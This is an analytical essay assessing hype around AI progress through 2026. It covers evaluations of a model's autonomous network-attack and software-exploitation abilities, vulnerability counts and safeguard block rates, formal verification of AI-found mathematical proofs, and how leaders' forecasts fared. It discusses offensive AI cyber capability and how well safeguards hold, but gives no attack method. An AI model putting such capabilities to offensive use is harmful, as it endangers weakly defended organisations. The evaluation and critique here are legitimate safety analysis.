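The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI acknowledged these limits. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access, but that it could not say how the model would do against good defences.

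The critics are right that the test was easy in this respect. But many real organisations have weak defences, and the result is worrying for them.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It also reported on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
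|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview would come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones. The results on Cooling Tower make luck a less likely explanation.

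Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in many tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. They were right about the earlier version of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's partners had the newer one. Anthropic was also right that similar abilities would spread soon, since GPT-5.5 had matched the earlier version by May.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

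Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as separate skills. An attacker needs to find a weakness in a program and then exploit it by working out how to use it to make the program misbehave.

Anthropic's claim of a leap holds up well for exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of this skill, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's own comparison showed a much bigger jump. Carlini and colleagues had models try to exploit flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

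The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 level, and in May 262 percent more. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Project Glasswing also funded an enormous amount of searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

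One good piece of evidence for the critics' view came from the startup AISLE, which reported that even some small models that anyone can download recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than discovering it, and a proper comparison would also count how often the small models raised false alarms about sound code.

The other case is curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose code is among the most thoroughly checked in the world. Its developers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, one of which was real but not serious. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

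Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview might be comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. Its advantage over them was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Schneier had said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. That goes too far, as does Anthropic's word "leap" when applied to finding them.

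The claim that the model outdoes all but the most skilled people has reasonable support for work on a program's code. Mozilla's engineers also compared the model to elite researchers. The claim has less support for breaking into a well-run organisation, because AISI's simulations had no defenders.

### How many flaws, and how serious

Anthropic first claimed thousands of serious vulnerabilities by extrapolating from a small sample. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. A report published on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave better figures. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent deserved the rating. If the checked flaws were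 typical of all 6,202 with such ratings, about 3,900 were serious. The claim of thousands was therefore justified, even without counting the flaws that partners found in their own products.

On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) lists what its models had found in open-source software by 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
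| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 3,225 went directly to the developers without an independent check, so some of them may be false alarms.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the same record "a staggering failure" and counts only 217 repairs. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats that figure. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's detailed list marks 217 flaws as fixed, while the total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which developers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report.

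Even 629 is only about 12 percent of the flaws reported. The share is low partly because developers have little time. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic in May to slow down. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is repaired, so 37,966 is a poor measure of what the project has achieved.

VulnCheck has a better case when it questions the quality of the reports. Curl's developers received 34 reports from a scanner that Anthropic launched in October. They rejected 19, rated six as minor and had nine left to assess. Anthropic's figure of 94.2 percent real flaws covers only the findings that the security firms checked, and it includes duplicates and flaws that developers see no need to fix. Cornelißen also mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The models find many real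 flaws but overrate their severity.

Anthropic's largest figure has the weakest support. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the company said in October that Project Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey. Outsiders can't inspect what the partners found in their private code. The estimate may also be too high, since partners who found many vulnerabilities may have been more willing to answer.

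### Whether the danger was real

VulnCheck argues that the evidence doesn't support the "danger narrative", because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. But Anthropic restricted the model so that defenders could deal with the flaws first. We would expect few attacks whether this plan had worked or the danger had been exaggerated, so we can't tell from the figure which is true. Attacks in which criminals used a similar model to find and exploit unreported flaws would be more relevant evidence.

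Such attacks could do great damage. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) cites a Verizon study of more than 22,000 data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent of cases and by using stolen credentials in 13 percent. The study shows how much unrepaired flaws matter, but not how many of the attackers used AI. Anthropic said only that the consequences "could" be severe, a modest claim that is reasonable even though nobody has yet shown that they would be.

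Anthropic's release of two related models on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, was the step that looked most like marketing. Mythos 5 went to selected defenders and providers of critical software. The public got Claude Fable 5, which passes high-risk requests to an older model, according to the unofficial site mythos.one. A sceptic could say Anthropic had spent two months advertising a product before putting it on sale.

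Anthropic can reply that it said in April it wanted to release such models with safeguards, and that it still kept the version with fewer safeguards for trusted users. This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but the timing is awkward. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5. It may have been close to finishing better safeguards, or it may have lowered its standard.

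Outside tests of Fable 5's safeguards at the time of release would help to settle this. Anthropic's October figures are for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 50 simulated attack tasks. Its safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for security staff with the lowest level of special access. They blocked none for approved penetration testers, and the model then completed 34. These results show that the safeguards have an effect, but not how well they hold up against someone determined to get around them.

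### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Bender and Hanna object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens among the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

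Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's were about benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

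Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. But the difference was just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

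This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It doesn't show what happens after years of such headlines, and it is weak evidence about the people Bender and Hanna had most in mind, such as senators and journalists, who have limited time and must leave out one subject to discuss another.

The experiments give some support to the idea of criti-hype, because the warnings made AI seem more powerful. But thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe is different from wanting to buy it, and Hoes and Gilardi did not report whether the warnings affected people's interest in buying it.

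### How a profitable warning can be true

The ability to find software flaws makes Mythos Preview both dangerous and worth paying for, because attackers and the software's owners can both use it. Even a completely accurate warning about that ability therefore advertises the model.

A motive to exaggerate still makes a warning weaker evidence. Suppose people think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if it was. If the developer would warn about a harmless model only 5 percent of the time, the chance of danger after a warning is

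(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 89 percent.

If publicity is so valuable that the developer would warn about a harmless model 60 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 39 percent. If the developer would warn about harmless and dangerous models equally often, the chance stays at 30 percent. In that case people should ignore the warning and look for other evidence, but the warning gives them no reason to think the model is safer than before.

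Marcus quotes another friend as saying it is "impossible to disentangle" real concern from fear-mongering used as marketing. That may be true of a single vague statement, but there is more evidence to judge by in the Mythos case.

80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argued that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by holding the model back. If so, the warning was expensive, unlike the kind described in Undark. But Anthropic would have given up less revenue if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model. Martin observed that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity.

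Letting AISI test the model and publishing unflattering numbers, such as the 629 repairs, also count in Anthropic's favour. Internal documents would be better evidence, because a company exaggerating for publicity should sound calmer in private. The private version of Anthropic's August statement about the speed of its research contained a more dramatic estimate than the public version. That statement concerned a different subject, however, and nobody has published a similar comparison for Mythos.

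Critics can have commercial motives too. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and, as Cornelißen notes, ended its criticism of Anthropic by promoting its own products. Cornelißen runs a small AI service that searches for flaws.

Anthropic's conduct looks least convincing on when the restriction would end. It said in April and May that it needed stronger safeguards, but it set no measurable standard for them. It could have said, for example, that it would release a model of this class once outside experts had spent a month trying to get around the safeguards and failed. Readers could then have checked in June whether Anthropic had met that condition.

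## AI in mathematics: from a withdrawn claim to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians agree in advance that a proof other people can check settles a claim, whereas Anthropic has no such agreed standard for its safeguards. This standard let mathematicians expose a false claim about AI within hours in October 2025 and confirm a much bigger claim within a day in November 2026.

### Ten problems that other people had already solved

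The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that became famous, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He wrote that it had also made progress on 11 others, and that all of these problems had "been open for decades".

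Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found existing papers that already solved the problems. An "open" listing on Bloom's website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Ha (2025), in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*, quotes Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun: "Hoisted by their own GPTards." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, commented "this is embarrassing".

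eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* explains how the claim grew over several posts. The first was accurate and concerned a single problem, which GPT-5 had settled "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Weil changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", which turned a claim about how the problems were listed into a claim that no one had solved them.

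The charge of hype was right. Weil's claim went beyond the evidence, and his employer stood to gain from it. Hassabis and LeCun worked for competitors and had their own reasons to welcome his mistake, but the correction didn't depend on them, because Bloom had no model to sell and anyone could confirm what he said by reading the papers.

Marcus fairly wrote that GPT-5 had, "oversimplifying slightly", crawled the web for solutions to problems people had already solved. Some other critics drew too much from the episode. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "regurgitated" the answers "as its own". In the first case, at least, GPT-5 had recognised that the solution was someone else's, and Weil presented the answers as new. Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking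 ever fuzzier". A false announcement is good evidence of how much care a company takes with its announcements, but weak evidence of what its next model will be able to do.

GPT-5's work was useful. Bloom knows these problems as well as anyone and had missed the papers, and a mathematician who had started work on one of the ten might have spent months repeating a finished proof. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Terence Tao and other mathematicians took the episode as a lesson in AI's usefulness. Bloom objected to the wording. "No need to describe it as something it's not!" he wrote, as Futurism's *Do the Math* reported.

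### The first original proofs

Three months later, in January 2026, people working with AI solved some Erdős problems that really had been open, according to the news page of Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which says that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface grows only very slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed on 1 August with ten more results on long-standing problems.

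So within months of Weil deleting the post, AI had begun doing what he described. That doesn't excuse the post, which reported an existing result and had to be true when he wrote it.

The next result was much bigger. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven "Millennium" problems, and by 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Another asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow, as described by the Navier-Stokes equations, must stay smooth or can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that it can break down, with a version in Lean. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inward, its core shrinking as it spins faster, until the speed at some point in the fluid becomes infinite after a finite time.

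The proof is correct, but some mathematicians doubt that it answers the question they cared about. The institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's model proved the two that amount to a disproof, according to *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026). Those versions allow an outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". The proof shows that a carefully designed force can make a flow break down, but not that this can happen without an outside force. Engineers can still use the equations to design aircraft, and the proof doesn't make them "fatally flawed", as *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) described them on the day of the announcement.

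The prize is still undecided. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's evaluation was "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) added that the institute's rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. OpenAI has said it will not claim the money.

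OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released on 6 October, reported results on 372 more problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about the limits of computation. One problem it bears on is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the best split takes too long for large networks, but a known method quickly finds one at least 87.8 percent as good. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is as hard as solving the problem exactly, and it implies similar limits for many other problems.

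*As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of an AI proof. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games conjecture for years. Her first impression of the AI proof was that it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

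Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Researchers who studied AI predictions in 2012 had used this problem as their example of an insight that nobody can schedule. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers, and it limits how far the count of primes can differ from the standard estimate. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

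Instead of publishing a paper, Alpöge posted a four-page note and the source code of a 17-million-line proof in Lean, as *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. Checking this one by hand would have taken many years, but volunteers finished checking it by computer the next day.

### What a formal proof checks

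Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people to check. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in. A person has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended theorem.

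Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers, and a programmer might write it as

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> ≠ c<sup>n</sup>.

This statement is false despite looking right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean would therefore reject any attempt to prove it.

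A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the programmer also required c to be smaller than a. Then c<sup>n</sup> is smaller than a<sup>n</sup> alone, so a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> can never equal c<sup>n</sup>. Lean would accept this short argument, and someone could carelessly announce it as a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

OpenAI's October release shows how easily the phrase "checked in Lean" can mislead. Xena counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, so anyone who assumed it did would have overstated the company's claim.

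Xena's post set out four questions to ask about any such proof. It appeared eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could suspect the checkers of inventing the questions to suit him. The communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, applied the questions in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | Who has to answer it | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
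|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what the theorem means? | People who know the subject and Lean | Yes; experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | A computer, often a large one | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | A computer program that compares the two | Two independent programs found that it does |
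| Is every step of the proof valid? | Preferably several checking programs | Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted it |

Answering the last question takes several programs because a checker can have faults too. Earlier in 2026, Lean had a "soundness bug", a fault that could let a false proof through. Two of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, as long as the usual axioms of set theory are consistent.

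Anyone can in principle repeat such a check, but it takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rubinstein checked the Riemann proof on his university's servers, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He published his scripts so that others could repeat the check.

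The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for the human part of the work, because its statement is short and experts had agreed on it before anyone had a proof to promote. Other statements are much harder to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. An announcement of that kind deserves more questions than Alpöge's did, because in mid-November Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

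A theorem can also be formally proved without anyone learning why it is true. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in the language of ordinary number theory but proves none of them outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true, but the evidence doesn't yet show that they understand the proof.

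### What people had expected

These results came much sooner than most AI researchers expected. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize rank. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, but AI solved one 21 months after the survey.

A researcher who gave the median answer, 2054, may still have thought an earlier date possible. Assuming the same chance every year, that answer implies about 2.3 percent a year, or about 4 percent by September 2026. Events with a 4 percent chance do happen, but if the typical AI researcher thought a result this soon was that unlikely, most can't have been well informed about how fast models were improving at mathematics.

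Todd, who had taken fast progress more seriously than most, gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in the benchmark FrontierMath, and having a new idea. Many sceptics made the same distinction. It was a reasonable guess, and mathematics was a good place to test it because nobody can look up the answer to a problem that really is open.

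In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would succeed with open mathematical problems. Todd names him as one of the few people who did. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was right about Weil's report of a present result, but that gave him no special insight into Schmidt's forecast, which he got wrong. One success doesn't make Schmidt a reliable forecaster, since someone who makes enough bold predictions will occasionally be right. But "pure fantasy" implies that the forecast had no basis, and it plainly had some.

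The charge of hype lasted well into 2026. The Leiden Declaration issued its warning to governments in June, a month after OpenAI announced the unit-distance result. A government that responded by discounting AI's mathematical abilities would have been badly misinformed by the end of the year.

### What people can still exaggerate

Even when a proof is certain, people can exaggerate how much of it the AI did. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in the line below. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge on "this achievement" without mentioning Claude, while Rubinstein calls it the Alpöge/Claude proof.

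Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the general approach used in the Navier-Stokes proof, in which an outside force makes a flow break down. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, then worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished work. But OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

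It thought this unlikely, and a model could have learned the general approach from published papers. Even so, saying that AI solved the problem from scratch would be an exaggeration. Dismissing the model's part as copying would also be wrong, since Córdoba said that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock" at the result.

Outsiders could better judge the division of labour between people and models if companies published the prompts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only ten of the proofs in the October release came with prompts. Those ten also had summaries of the model's attempts, which OpenAI called reasoning traces. For the other proofs, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model solved the problem from a one-line request or a mathematician steered it for days.

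The cost of solving Navier-Stokes depends on whether one counts the failures on other problems. OpenAI had up to 10,000 agents work on all six remaining Millennium problems and a few others, and they solved Navier-Stokes after 88 hours. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text), 130 billion of them on Navier-Stokes. Willison calculates that all the tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts Navier-Stokes alone at about $6.5 million. The $15 million figure is a better guide to the cost of finding a solution when one doesn't know beforehand which problem the agents will solve. OpenAI's actual costs may differ because it used an internal model.

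Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to get 372 results. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total comes to roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still cheap for professional research.

The number of problems posed, 4,000, is also needed to judge the model's ability. The model produced something worth publishing on 9 percent of them. OpenAI described 63 percent of those results as full solutions, or about 234, which is 6 percent of the problems posed. That is extraordinary for open problems, some of which experts had failed to solve for decades. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. On this evidence, it is still a long way from that. By contrast, OpenAI presented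 its August results as "a selection", and readers can't work out a success rate without knowing how many problems the company tried.

Some of the October results are also uncertain. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, notes that OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues". OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof. A news story that counts hundreds of solved problems should therefore give the number of formal proofs separately.

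Success in mathematics is evidence, but not proof, of what AI can do elsewhere. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) lists the Navier-Stokes and Riemann results among the reasons to take talk of superintelligence seriously, but he remains sceptical about how quickly it will arrive and how much it will change. This is a sensible use of the evidence, because the proofs show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already written, and they make it more likely that models will find new ideas in other fields.

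Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. The problems are already precisely stated, no experiments are needed, and a computer can recognise a correct answer, which helps in both training and testing. A model can be wrong thousands of times and still succeed if a checker finds the one correct attempt. A doctor choosing a treatment or a minister choosing a tax has no such checker and may not learn for years whether the choice was good.

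Formal checking may not fully explain AI's success in mathematics. OpenAI's agents reached their Navier-Stokes solution before it was translated into Lean, which took another 17 hours, so they had apparently judged correctly that their argument worked before Lean confirmed it. That suggests some ability to recognise good reasoning without a formal check. However, GPT-6 Astra, the model that did the translation, also botched its pilot experiment for Epoch AI.

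## Company leaders, forecasting panels and sceptics scored against events

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

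Todd has a stake in the result of his scorecard, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. His scorecard implies that they were wrong. He marks down his own forecasts, but mostly for being too slow, which supports the same conclusion.

### Amodei's prediction about code

The best-known forecast by a company leader came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 10 March 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." the code.

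The first statement is a forecast with a deadline of 10 September 2025. The second is only a claim that something may happen, so no outcome could refute it. Amodei also said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure. He therefore expected AI to make programmers more productive before it replaced them.

He did not specify whose code he meant. Most listeners would take "the code" to mean software in general, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used the reading most favourable to him and examined only his own company, a little over seven months after the prediction. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared programs. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. With single-use scripts included, the company's total was probably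 closer to 90 percent than to 50.

So the forecast was wrong at the deadline even on the favourable reading. Amodei didn't admit this. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Later he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He limited the claim to many teams only after Benioff repeated it. Journalists reported the first answer, which Redwood Research blames more on Amodei than on them.

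Redwood Research's estimate relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it. Its writer had also expected Amodei to be wrong, and guessed that a full forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given the actual outcome just over twice the probability. For example, if Amodei's words implied a 65 percent chance of success within six months, and so a 35 percent chance of failure, a forecaster who gave failure a 75 percent chance would have beaten him by about 1.1 bits.

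Anthropic has since published its own count in *When AI builds itself*, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a statement by Google's chief executive. Figures for the rest of the industry are mainly developers' estimates. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* averages these estimates across more than 500 organisations, and Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, describes a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains.

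| Whose code | When | Share written by AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Company's count |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research's estimate |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Company's count |
| Google | April 2026 | 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn | Company's statement |
| More than 500 organisations | Early 2026 | About 30% | Developers' estimates |
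| JetBrains survey | 2026 | 47% | Developers' answers |

The last two rows differ by 17 points, probably because the surveys had different respondents and questions. A third survey, which EconoTimes also mentions, found 42 percent for 2025, but it included code that AI had "significantly assisted". Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

Fourteen months after the prediction, the share of code written by AI was approaching 90 percent at Anthropic and was a third or a half at the typical company. Some individuals had gone further. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. The same week, Fortune (2026) judged the prediction largely true of Anthropic but not of most other businesses, where it put the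 share at 20 to 40 percent. It also gave Amodei's deadline as six to nine months, three months later than the one he had set.

Todd's rule of thumb holds here on a generous reading. What Anthropic promised within six months took more than 14 at the company itself, and it hasn't happened for software in general. But anyone who dismissed the promise as hype in March 2025 would have been badly prepared for the rise in AI's share of Anthropic's code, from almost nothing to four-fifths in little more than a year.

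But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it helps. Suppose a programmer spends 40 percent of the week writing code and the rest on design, review and meetings. If AI does 90 percent of the writing and its code needs no checking, the same work takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the time, so the programmer is about 1.6 times as productive. Redwood Research guessed that the gain at 90 percent would be less than twofold, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody needed much. A reader of the post thought it would be at least fourfold. That would require programmers to spend about 83 percent of their week writing code, or AI to take over much of their other work too.

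Amodei made a much larger forecast in the same talk. He said that in two, three or perhaps four years there would be models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, able to do anything a person can do on a computer. He was 70 or 80 percent confident and said people might spend ten years laughing at him if he was wrong. The earliest of those dates is March 2027.

### The GPT-5 launch and the "hype correction"

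OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had encouraged high expectations. He told reporters that using the model was like talking to a PhD-level expert in anything, and the day before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*.

The launch went badly. GPT-5 combined several models with a switch that sent each question to a faster or a more careful one. The switch broke on the first day, so many people got worse answers than they should have. In the presentation, OpenAI showed a chart on which the bar for 52.8 percent was taller than the bar for 69.1 percent. It also withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users were attached to, and had to restore it for paying customers within days. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Less than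 a week after the launch, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility in the *New Yorker* that AI would not get much better.

Altman's description of GPT-5 as an expert in any subject was plainly hype. In METR's tests, the model failed every attempt at about a third of the software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours.

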